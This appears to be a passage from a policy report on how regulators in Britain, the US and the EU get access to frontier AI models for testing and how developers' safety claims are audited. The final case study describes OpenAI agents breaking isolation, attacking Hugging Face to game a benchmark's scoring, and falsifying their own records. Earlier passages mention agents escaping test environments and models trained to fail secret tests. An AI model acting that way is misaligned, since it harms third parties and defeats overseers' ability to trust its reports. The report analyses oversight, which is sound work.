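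There are good reasons to exempt research. Developers train many experimental models that they soon discard, and can't assess a model fully until they have built it. Requiring permission for each experiment would overwhelm a regulator with paperwork about harmless models. But the exemption is based on the assumption that a model can't do much damage until someone sells it, which has become harder to believe. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points to recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems. A thief could also steal the weights of a model that its developer never intended to release.

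California's SB 53 requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Officials learn what each developer concluded, but they get no access to the model and have to rely on the developer's judgement.

### What British MPs want, and what the government has offered

Two British parliamentary committees reached similar views on access within about two months. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that regulators could neither test AI systems before release nor block those with unacceptable risks, as ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports. The committee proposed a single oversight body with legal powers and, according to Mondaq, a statutory footing for UK AISI.

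The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee followed in November with a more detailed plan. It wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from UK AISI. The Society for Computers & Law sets out the main proposals:

- Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to give independent evaluators "meaningful access" and provide evidence for their safety claims.
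- They would have to complete a safety assessment before deployment and submit it to independent scrutiny. A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment.
- The regulator could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks its developer can't control.

The power to pause training and testing would cover the models that may fall outside the AI Act. Under voluntary testing, nobody has to act when the public body judges a model to be riskier than the developer does. The plan also addresses this weakness, which better access can't fix.

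Keeping the regulator separate from UK AISI could help the institute keep developers' cooperation. Developers share safeguard details with it, probably in part because it can't punish them. If its staff could also block a release, companies might have lawyers check every answer and stop giving informal help with elicitation. But a regulator that didn't test models itself would depend on the institute's findings, and developers would soon realise that telling UK AISI something was much like telling the regulator. The law would need to say which information UK AISI must pass on.

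The government has not accepted the case for such a law. In August, Narayan said ministers would consider regulation if voluntary testing no longer protected the public. At the Labour conference that autumn, just after the dispute over access, he said he wasn't going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that its copyright law already makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that John Buyers, a technology lawyer, thinks Narayan overstated the law. Either way, a rule about training in Britain does not help UK AISI test a model trained in California.

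The Prime Minister has proposed an international agreement on AI, the "Manchester compact", which he wants the G20 countries to sign at their summit in November 2027, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He also announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered UK AISI's help with independent evaluation (IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*). The compact could eventually include rules on access, but it is a year away, and several generations of models are likely to appear before then.

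### Models that anyone can download

None of these negotiations are necessary once a developer publishes a model's weights. A public institute can then keep its test questions secret, train away the model's refusals, read all of its reasoning, and repeat the tests a year later on the same version. The developer can't withdraw access if it dislikes the results.

UK AISI did not need the developers' permission to test two Chinese models with public weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, for a comparison it published in July 2026. On cyber tasks, they performed about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. The comparison covered only two models, and the gap may be wider for other dangers or harder tasks.

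A regulator could use the gap as a rough warning period. If a closed model released in January proves dangerously good at cyberattacks, then going by the July figures, a downloadable model of similar ability could appear between May and August. Software companies would have until then to fix the flaws it could exploit. But the regulator gets the full warning only if it can test the closed model promptly, so losing access to American models would also leave Britain less prepared for Chinese ones.

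The drawback is that testing happens too late to prevent a release. If a tester finds that a downloadable model gives beginners serious help with a weapon, the developer can delete its own copy, but thousands of other people may have copies. A staged release helps a little. Testers could begin testing Kimi K3 in the eleven days between its launch as a service and the planned release of its weights. But they would have needed the company's agreement to get a version without safeguards or to postpone the release of the weights.

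The case for compulsory testing before release is therefore strongest for models whose weights will be published, even though regulators need the least help from developers once those models are out. The British committee includes the need for stronger safeguards for irreversible releases among the ten gaps it identifies. A law could, for example, require a developer to offer a model only as a service for three months before publishing the weights. That would delay useful research and small companies' products, and it would bind only developers that the law can reach.

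### Developers in another country

The country where a developer is based has the most control over who may access its models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, because of a disputed flaw in the safeguards. As written, the order would have covered British government testers as well as foreign criminals. Anthropic suspended the models for everyone a day later.

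Two weeks after the order, the department restored access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to Fortune (2026). It lifted the order at the end of June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes this as part of a pattern of reversals, which makes it hard for other governments to plan their testing around American decisions.

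A foreign regulator's power comes mainly from its own market. The AI Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, and Britain could pass a similar law. Developers have a strong incentive to comply when the market is large and the product is for sale there. The incentive is much weaker for a model like Mythos 5.1, which its developer gives to a few chosen partners and may not offer in that country at all. If the US government forbade a developer to share a model that the EU had demanded, the developer might have to leave the European market to avoid breaking either law. Europeans would then lose the product but could still face attackers who used it from elsewhere.

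Smaller countries can improve their chances of getting access by testing models together. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in September that the EU would work with partners such as Britain and Canada on evaluating models. UK AISI has agreements with Germany and Australia, and the business committee wants Britain to make model access one of the aims of its G20 presidency. A developer would find it harder to ignore a shared demand from the EU, Britain and Canada than three separate ones. American companies also have more reason to share models with testers who find problems that their own staff missed. Neither a shared demand nor skilled testing would have overridden the June order, and Narayan has acknowledged that a country using someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

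A government that can't get a closed model early can still buy access after launch, with the safeguards on, unless the developer restricts who may use it. With downloadable models from China, the government can run the full set of tests but has little influence over the release. It could forbid companies in its territory to offer a dangerous model, though people could keep running copies they already had. The test results would then be most useful to the hospitals, banks and software companies that have to defend themselves against the model.

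## The classified United States threshold of 2026

The United States, home to most of the leading developers, began to set its own capability threshold on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order told security officials to build a classified test of how well AI models carry out cyberattacks and to decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". This is probably the clearest case so far of a government setting its own threshold instead of adopting a developer's.

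### What the order provides

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, requires three departments to build the test together: the Treasury, the Department of War through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through its cyber defence agency, CISA. They must consult several others, including the National Cyber Director in the White House and the Commerce Department's standards institute. The director of the NSA, the country's electronic intelligence agency, makes the key determination. The text is not entirely clear about what that determination is. Read strictly, it is where the threshold lies, though it presumably also covers whether a particular model has crossed it.

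Developers have no formal part in that determination, and officials share their assessments with them "as appropriate". The order also doesn't mention CAISI, which has agreements to test five developers' models. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) reported that a Commerce Department spokesperson declined to answer questions about the omission.

The next steps are voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", whom it chooses together with the government. The order counts the 30 days back from this planned release to partners, which comes before public release, although news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. For example, if a developer planned to give a model to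 a few banks and power companies on 31 May and to the public on 31 July, it would give the government access on 1 May at the earliest. Officials would then have 30 days before any partner used the model and three months before the public did.

The order provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This clause doesn't forbid licences, though people often describe the order as doing so. An essay in Just Security argues that the president could not have created a mandatory scheme of this kind anyway without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. The clause also doesn't stop officials from restricting a model under another law, and they did so ten days after the signing.

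The classified threshold also does less than the capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks. Designation only triggers an invitation to share the model, and doesn't oblige anyone to add a safeguard or delay a release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that designation depends on cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but gave beginners serious help with a biological weapon would fall outside the scheme.

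### Two interventions without a threshold

The order gave officials 60 days to finish the test and the rules for using it. In the meantime the government intervened twice.

The first intervention came on 12 June, when the Commerce Department ordered a block on foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which led Anthropic to suspend both models for everyone. The Brennan Center (2026) describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Amazon's report of a jailbreak apparently prompted the order. Transformer calls the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold.

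If that account is right, the government still relied on a developer's information, though the developer was Amazon, which has its own frontier models. A jailbreak report can show that someone got past the safeguards, but officials would also need to know how much damage the model could then do, and how much of that damage was already possible with other models on sale. CAISI could have tested both under its agreement with Anthropic, and may have done so without publishing the result.

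The order's legal basis was also shaky. American export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. This "deemed export" rule would explain why the order covered Anthropic's foreign staff. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that the rule is hard to apply here, because a model's user has at most potential access to controlled information that the model hasn't yet written, and the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access does not count as release. The department might instead have put the models themselves on its list of controlled items, but the entry for model weights was to come from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025.

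De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, counts a nineteen-day shutdown, which would fit an order that ran from 12 to 30 June inclusive. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that officials worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models returned. That sounds like a repair to the safeguards rather than a finding about what the models could do. De Mooy notes that the government had published no criteria, so outsiders could not judge whether the repair was necessary or sufficient.

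Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 series, which includes GPT-5.6 Sol, only to a limited number of organisations that the federal government had vetted. OpenAI launched the models publicly on 9 July.

It is harder to tell what evidence the government had in this case. Stratfor, Forlini and De Mooy describe pressure, cooperation and vetting, but none describes a government test result. Officials may have relied on OpenAI's own rating of GPT-5.6 Sol as High for cyberattacks. They may also have had classified findings, since the NSA was building its test at the time. The government is at least better informed than the developer when it comes to vetting customers, because its intelligence agencies know more about which organisations are likely to leak or misuse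 a model. De Mooy adds that the criteria for choosing customers remain unpublished.

Officials may have been right to worry in both episodes. UK AISI's tests in July, in which Mythos 5 targeted a real software project, suggest that the concern about that model had some basis. But when the government acted against Anthropic, it had not stated a threshold that the company could have checked its models against beforehand.

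### The framework and the companies that commented on it

The order called for the classified test and its threshold by 1 August, along with a "voluntary framework" for how developers would ask about a model, hand it over and choose trusted partners. Officials were to design the framework "with AI developers", but the order gave developers no such role in the test. Accounts of industry influence often conflate the test with the framework.

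Developers had reportedly already tried to shape the order. An earlier draft reportedly set the access period at 90 days, and law firm A&O Shearman describes the cut to 30 as a compromise between the national security and anti-regulation factions in the administration. Pixelmind AI's *Trump's AI Executive Order Lands Thursday With a 90-Day Pre-Release Window*, a news summary that credits Axios, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for something closer to 14 days. If so, they got part of what they wanted, though officials had their own reasons to shorten the period. Trump had pulled a draft in May, hours before he was due to sign it, over concerns that it could slow American firms in the race with China.

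Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the three largest labs, then gave the administration feedback on a draft of the framework before the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Data Privacy and Security Insider wrote that the National Cyber Director's office reportedly sent them the draft and that they submitted their edits jointly. A White House official told Axios that the administration was dealing with "many more" companies than those three. But Semafor's sources said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen details of the framework on the morning of a 4 August briefing. Both accounts could be true if the companies had seen a July draft but not the final version.

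Enterprise DNA's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Writing the Rules They Must Clear* makes a stronger claim, that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI co-designed the criteria for which models face review. The page comes from a data-training company and credits a TechTimes article of 28 July. It deserves little weight. It describes the review as mandatory, which the order's text contradicts. The companies it names are also the five that have testing agreements with the Commerce Department, listed in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), so someone may have mistaken cooperation on tests for a role in writing the criteria. The better-sourced reports support a more modest claim, that three companies edited a draft of the procedure.

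Even so, the version of the procedure that officials presented on 4 August defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of that day. Officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It is unclear how this wording relates to the NSA's threshold, which should determine by a score whether a model is covered. In September, another Axios story, also headed *Scoop* (2026), quoted a source who summarized the definition as the government telling companies that they know when they are making a new frontier model, "you know what I mean".

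If that is how it works in practice, the developer makes the first judgement. A company that doesn't think its model qualifies has no reason to ask, and the NSA never runs its test.

Some of the other reported contents are more demanding:

- During the review, the model would sit in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it.
- Employees would have limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean the developer's own staff, which would restrict a company's internal use of an unreleased model.
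- A mix of administration officials would carry out the review, with no single agency in charge.
- Companies should submit models as close to launch as possible.

Because the request is for nearly finished models, officials would test something close to what customers get. But such a model may arrive with its refusals and filters on, and by then the company will have spent most of the development money and be eager to sell.

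Forlini reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended the meeting on 4 August. Google reportedly attended too. The White House did not let them scan or photograph the document, so even the companies that took part are working largely from memory. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, according to Conner in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

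### Arguments over the secrecy

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test tasks. A developer that knew them could train its model to fail them while leaving the rest of its hacking ability intact, or to pass them if customers came to see designation as a mark of quality. Publishing the tasks would also show foreign intelligence services which attacks American officials think a model might manage. A realistic test may also contain unfixed software flaws, and publishing those would help attackers directly.

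These reasons apply less well to the threshold. De Mooy accepts that governments may reasonably review dangerous technology before release, and she points to American export rules as a precedent. For decades the government published the limits, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a processor, and kept its assessment methods classified. An equivalent for AI might be a public rule covering any model that can take over a defended company network without human help in at least half its attempts. The design of the test network would stay secret.

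The comparison is imperfect because a company that makes encryption software can count the bits in its own keys, but an AI developer can't run a secret test on its own model. The developer would know roughly what the NSA was looking for but would have to guess its model's score. De Mooy proposes a public screen, based on computing power or a simple measure of capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. The classified test would then determine whether the model met the threshold.

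It is harder to see why the framework itself has to be secret. The order doesn't classify the framework, and most of its reported contents are ordinary administrative rules about who sees what and when. Some details of how the government stores the models might help a thief, but officials could remove those and publish the rest. When asked, a White House official told Axios only that they wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" an unclassified document to everyone.

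Critics object to the arrangement for different reasons. Nolan quotes Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, as saying that a rulebook known only to tech companies can't protect the public. She also quotes Adam Thierer of R Street, who calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and considers it more burdensome than anything the Biden administration did. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told his followers that rules for such an important technology can't be both secret and voluntary.

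Their most serious objection is the loss of public scrutiny. Outsiders wouldn't know if the NSA had set its threshold so high that no model will reach it for years, or if officials had moved it to spare one company or catch another. Transformer found it hard to tell whether the June action against Anthropic reflected a concern for safety or the administration's dislike of the company, and five Democratic senators wrote to complain of an "unpredictable approach", according to Fortune (2026). On this point, a company's own threshold is easier to criticise than the government's. OpenAI's method has weaknesses, but the company published its definition of Critical and its reasons for concluding that GPT-6 Astra had reached it. The order doesn't require the NSA to announce whether it has designated a model or explain why.

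A developer that disagrees with the NSA also cannot appeal. The order creates no right enforceable in court against the government, whereas a developer designated by the EU can at least ask for a reassessment after six months. The lack of an appeal would matter little if designation led only to a voluntary review, but it matters more if officials treat refusing that review as a reason to act, or if customers avoid models that the government hasn't seen.

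Smaller companies fear this. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Companies that haven't seen the rules have to decide whether to opt in without knowing what they say. Nolan also reports a worry that customers will move to closed models that appear to have government approval. Staying outside the framework could also be an advantage, since a developer can then launch without waiting up to 30 days. So far there is more evidence of anxiety than of lost business, but publishing the framework would remove most of the unfair advantage with almost no downside.

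### Who needs whom

The NSA is well placed to decide what level of hacking ability is dangerous, and its staff can write test tasks without relying on OpenAI's definition of "hardened". Judging by the available reporting, developers shaped the procedure more than the threshold. The definition is therefore about as independent of the companies as any capability threshold for frontier AI has been, although the public has to take this largely on trust because of the secrecy.

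To apply that definition, the NSA needs the model.

| Kind of model | Can the government test it without the developer? | What the order adds |
|---|---|---|
| Closed and unreleased | No | Up to 30 days of access, if the developer agrees |
| Closed and on sale | Partly, with the safeguards on unless testers can break them | No power to restrict or withdraw it |
| Public weights | Yes | No power to restrict it, and the framework leaves it out |

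Excluding open models is odd from this point of view, because they are the ones officials could measure without help. The reported framework specifies that nothing in it restricts open models after release. A practical reason is that early access to a model anyone can download is useless. But nothing in the order's text prevents the NSA from running its test on Chinese models as they appear.

The developer of a closed model might test it, find it just below where they guess the classified threshold to be, and put it on sale without asking for a determination. If NSA staff then bought access as ordinary customers, got around the safeguards and found the model well above the threshold, the order would give them no next step. They could ask the company to cooperate, or they could look for another law to use, as the Commerce Department did in June.

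That possibility makes the scheme less voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that it is voluntary "in name only". De Mooy suggests that developers have probably concluded that resisting would hurt them more than complying. Anthropic took two models off the market within a day of an order with a doubtful legal basis, and OpenAI limited a launch without any publicly known order. A company that had seen this would hesitate to refuse the NSA a month's access to its next model.

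So the government probably depends less on developers' consent than the order's text suggests. But its pressure works only on companies it can hurt, and that pressure doesn't depend on the threshold. In June, officials got what they wanted before the NSA had set a threshold. They could apply the same pressure over a model below the threshold, and a court might block it even for a model above.

In another Just Security essay, a writer at a New York University centre calls the government's benchmark a "sturdy foundation" for mandatory review and regrets that the administration won't make the review binding. That preference is unsurprising, since the centre's director had proposed vetting AI models the way regulators vet drugs, but the essay is right that the review isn't binding. Bills in Congress might change that. One, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, includes security testing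 and independent audits for frontier systems. Another, the FRONTIER Act, would move oversight to a civilian-led body, where its co-sponsor Lori Trahan says people could see and question it. If Congress made access compulsory, a developer would still have to supply the model and a version without refusals, but it could no longer avoid the test by deciding for itself that its model didn't qualify.

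## Checking developers' safety claims

Testing a finished model can't settle everything a regulator needs to know. A developer also claims that it tested the model before using it internally, that its staff followed company rules, and that customers get the safeguards it describes in its report. To check claims like these, someone has to look at records and talk to people inside the company.

People use the word "audit" for several different jobs of this kind. Suppose a developer's framework promises to put every new model through 60 questions about hazardous laboratory work, and to add safeguards if the model scores 80% or more. Its latest model scored 72%, so the company released it without them. (The case is invented.) An auditor could make any of these checks:

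- A compliance check asks whether the company did what it promised. The auditor finds the test record, sees that the company tested the right version before release, and passes it.
- A results check asks whether 72% is correct. The auditor repeats the test with better prompts and more time, and the model scores 85%.
- A risk check asks whether the remaining danger is acceptable. The auditor might conclude that a model scoring 65% already gives beginners too much help, so the company drew its line in the wrong place.

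The same company passes the compliance check but fails the other two. A regulator that receives only the compliance check learns something useful about the company's honesty but still relies on the company's judgement about where to set the threshold.

### California's "trust but verify"

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about a developer's compliance with its framework. The state can punish a developer that breaks either rule, but only if it discovers the violation.

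*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them because companies hold much of the technical expertise. Government bodies then verify what the companies claim. The report supports this division because AI changes quickly. Detailed rules written too early could lock in bad policy, while waiting could leave people exposed, and disclosure produces evidence for better rules later.

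The part of this arrangement that relies on trusting developers is in force, but the law provides much less for verifying their claims. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) found no independent audit requirement in SB 53 and no dedicated regulator. According to an earlier analysis by Stanford Law School (2025), the bill still included a section on independent audits in August 2025, but legislators removed it before the bill passed.

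*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" and called independent verification necessary, citing the tobacco industry as an example of companies distorting what the public understood. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, quotes this passage in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) and expects that without independent verification California will enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. That seems right for checking whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. An official can read what a company promised in its published framework, but usually needs an employee, a leak or an accident to learn that the company did something else. SB 53 does protect whistleblowers, which makes employees more likely to come forward.

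The Carnegie report acknowledges that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. Its list of contributors shows how small the pool of experts is. Since finishing their work on it, one writer has joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. These moves don't discredit the report, but when a state looks for verifiers, the best candidates will often be people who have worked for a developer or soon will.

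### Illinois's yearly audits

Illinois's SB 315 is the only one of the three state laws, including California's, to require independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits are annual, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first counts as a large developer, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier AI safety and, according to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft, cannot have a financial interest in the developer. The law also sets rules for the auditor's access, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report and send them to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

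Lawyers differ in how they describe what the Illinois audit covers. Crowell & Moring write that auditors will examine "model risks and mitigations", which suggests an assessment of the risks themselves. But DLA Piper (2026) quote the law as requiring "an independent audit of compliance" with its section on safety frameworks, and Skadden write that the audit also includes an assessment of the company's internal controls. On that reading, the auditor would check compliance, looking at results only where the framework or the law includes a commitment about them, and would have no mandate to decide that the framework allows too much risk.

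Cooley (2026) calls this a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that the process works as intended. It improves on self-reporting because a company that skipped a promised test, or tested the wrong version of a model, would have to hide that from someone with access to its records.

The audit could also make frameworks worse by rewarding vague promises. A developer that promises to run a named test on every model, with a stated score as the limit, can fail its audit if it doesn't comply, while one that promises to "assess biological risks where appropriate" can satisfy almost any auditor. Even the best framework that Stelling and colleagues scored met only about a third of their criteria, so frameworks are already quite vague. Illinois requires them to cover particular subjects, including cybersecurity and the risks of internal use, but lets developers decide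 how precise to be.

SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have spent decades working out what that means for a company's finances, but nobody has done so for frontier AI. The first auditors will therefore largely have to invent the standard they apply, probably in discussion with the companies that hire them.

Having few potential clients also puts pressure on auditors to please them. If only five or six companies need an audit, an auditor that works for two of them would lose half its income from these audits by annoying one. Banning the auditor from owning shares in a developer doesn't remove this pressure. Illinois could reduce it by assigning auditors itself and collecting the fees from developers, or by requiring developers to give the attorney general a reason for replacing an auditor.

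### California's verifiers and its register

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026, but neither requires developers to have an audit.

SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The enacted text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designation. Developers may then choose whether to hire a designated verifier, and may pay it market rates as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

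Unusually, the verifier uses its own standard. An organization that applies for designation proposes benchmarks, metrics and methods, which the agency considers when deciding whether to designate it. The verifier can therefore check a model's risk against something other than the developer's framework. But the developer can choose among the designated verifiers, and has a clear reason to prefer the one with the most lenient methods. The agency would need to compare verifiers' standards with each other, as well as checking that each verifier appears competent.

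Earlier versions of the bill were stronger in different ways. In one, according to a California State Assembly analysis, a state commission would itself have written a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard". The original bill, as the law firm Pillsbury explained, offered developers a defence against some lawsuits if an approved body had certified their system. This gave companies a strong reason to submit to a check, though critics could fairly see it as granting immunity in exchange for certification. Under the enacted law, a court may treat an audit only as relevant evidence.

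Under SB 813, verifiers report to the agency and the legislature each year on their methods and funding. The bill doesn't require them to publish what they found about any particular model. It also doesn't specify what a developer has to show them, so their access depends on the contract.

The companion law, AB 1405, regulates those who do compliance audits under Californian law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public register by 1 January 2029, and only registered auditors may sell such audits from that date. The auditor gives its report to the company it audited. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

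The legislature softened one of AB 1405's independence rules before passing the bill. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law forbids them to seek or accept such a job while they are working on the audit. An auditor could therefore finish a favourable report and start discussing a job with the same company days later, unless the law's general ban on compromising relationships applied.

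By November the governor's advisers wanted the state to do much more. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they recommended setting baseline standards that every company must meet and requiring independent testing during training, development and deployment. These measures would add a results check, and a risk check against a public standard. The legislature has not yet acted on the recommendations.

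### Voluntary auditors and evaluators

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force. In *United States*, a survey of the new American requirements, the lawyer Tam groups it with the administration's other voluntary, industry-led safeguards. Several bills in Congress would make independent audits compulsory, but none has become law.

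An auditor of internal controls normally checks whether a company has procedures and whether its staff follow them, much like the compliance check in Illinois. It is still unclear who would choose the accord's auditors, what they could publish and what standard they would use. If each company settles these questions for itself, the accord will add little to what the better developers already do, and companies will face no legal penalty for ignoring their auditors' conclusions.

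Outside evaluators embedded in a developer could be more useful than yearly auditors. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding them. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who works inside a company for months can see failed tests, changes to drafts and warnings that managers overruled. None of that appears in a finished report, and a yearly auditor might not know to ask for it.

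Anthropic has promised one evaluator wide-ranging access, but there is little other public evidence so far of how such arrangements work in practice. The company's joint review of the Mythos 5 attack with UK AISI adds little, because the attack happened during the institute's own test and the institute already had much of the evidence. The terms that matter most are who selects the evaluators, who pays them, and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes. If the company alone decides these terms, it can also end the arrangement without anyone else's agreement.

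| Arrangement | Did the company follow its framework? | Are its test results right? | Is the remaining risk acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | The state can sue, but has no routine inspection | Not checked | Not checked |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Checked yearly from 2028 | Only where the framework or the law makes a promise about them | Not checked |
| SB 813 (California) | Possible, if the developer hires a verifier | Possible, if the developer hires a verifier | The verifier's opinion, by its own methods |
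| White House Accord | Probably | Unclear | Unclear |
| Embedded evaluators | Possible, depending on access | Possible, depending on access | At most advice to the company |

### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 provides the best evidence of what a voluntary check can achieve. OpenAI was running AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) on ExploitGym, a test of how well they exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but they got in contact, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

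The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, when Hugging Face cut the intruders off. It disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. An auditor who visited OpenAI on 17 July and read every incident record would have found nothing about the attack, because the company had not yet connected it to its agents. A check on a developer's claims can uncover what the developer hasn't noticed only if the checker looks at the raw records.

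On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

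OpenAI gave the investigators a copy of the agents' message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full written reasoning. The investigators also spoke at some length to nine OpenAI researchers. Few outside evaluators have had this much access to evidence of a serious failure, and OpenAI deserves credit for granting it while its own investigation was still under way.

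METR found from the records that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Their reasoning suggested that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so they could trick it. Many agents recognised that this was outside their task but went ahead.

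METR also estimated how complete its evidence was. It took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It concluded that its evidence covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This method tests the completeness of one set of records against another, so a regulator could use it whenever a developer hands over records.

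METR did not get such a complete set of transcripts until its third visit. The original plan was for a single two-day visit. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR reported to the company what was missing, OpenAI invited the team back and provided 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. If OpenAI had kept to the original plan, METR would have based its account on a much smaller sample that the company had picked, and nothing would have obliged OpenAI to provide more.

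METR could not confirm some things at all. It had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and couldn't question the internal model, which OpenAI had shut down. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent had falsified the record of its own actions. The cases METR found were small and obvious, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, for much of the analysis. METR noticed no lies in the model's work but was not confident it would catch them.

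OpenAI chose the period that METR reviewed, 26 June to 13 July. This excluded both the unsanctioned message boards that OpenAI's agents had used during training since May and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. METR also agreed not to assess the safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes. It didn't see OpenAI's report on the incident before publication, so METR's work doesn't confirm that report.

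The investigation therefore didn't fully fit any of the three checks. It established facts about one event, as a results check might, but didn't assess whether OpenAI had followed its framework or whether it was safe to continue. The Decoder reports that METR itself wants fuller investigations, which would trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and assess whether the developer's remedies would work. Those could take weeks or months.

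OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's account, apart from a general description of the terms. METR says that it disclosed every redaction important to its conclusions. In a footnote, it also says it was aware that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. METR stands by its findings and deserves credit for telling readers about this. But anyone who needs an invitation to the next investigation will feel the same pressure. American air-crash investigators don't, because the law gives them access without the airline's consent.

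### How banks measured their own risk

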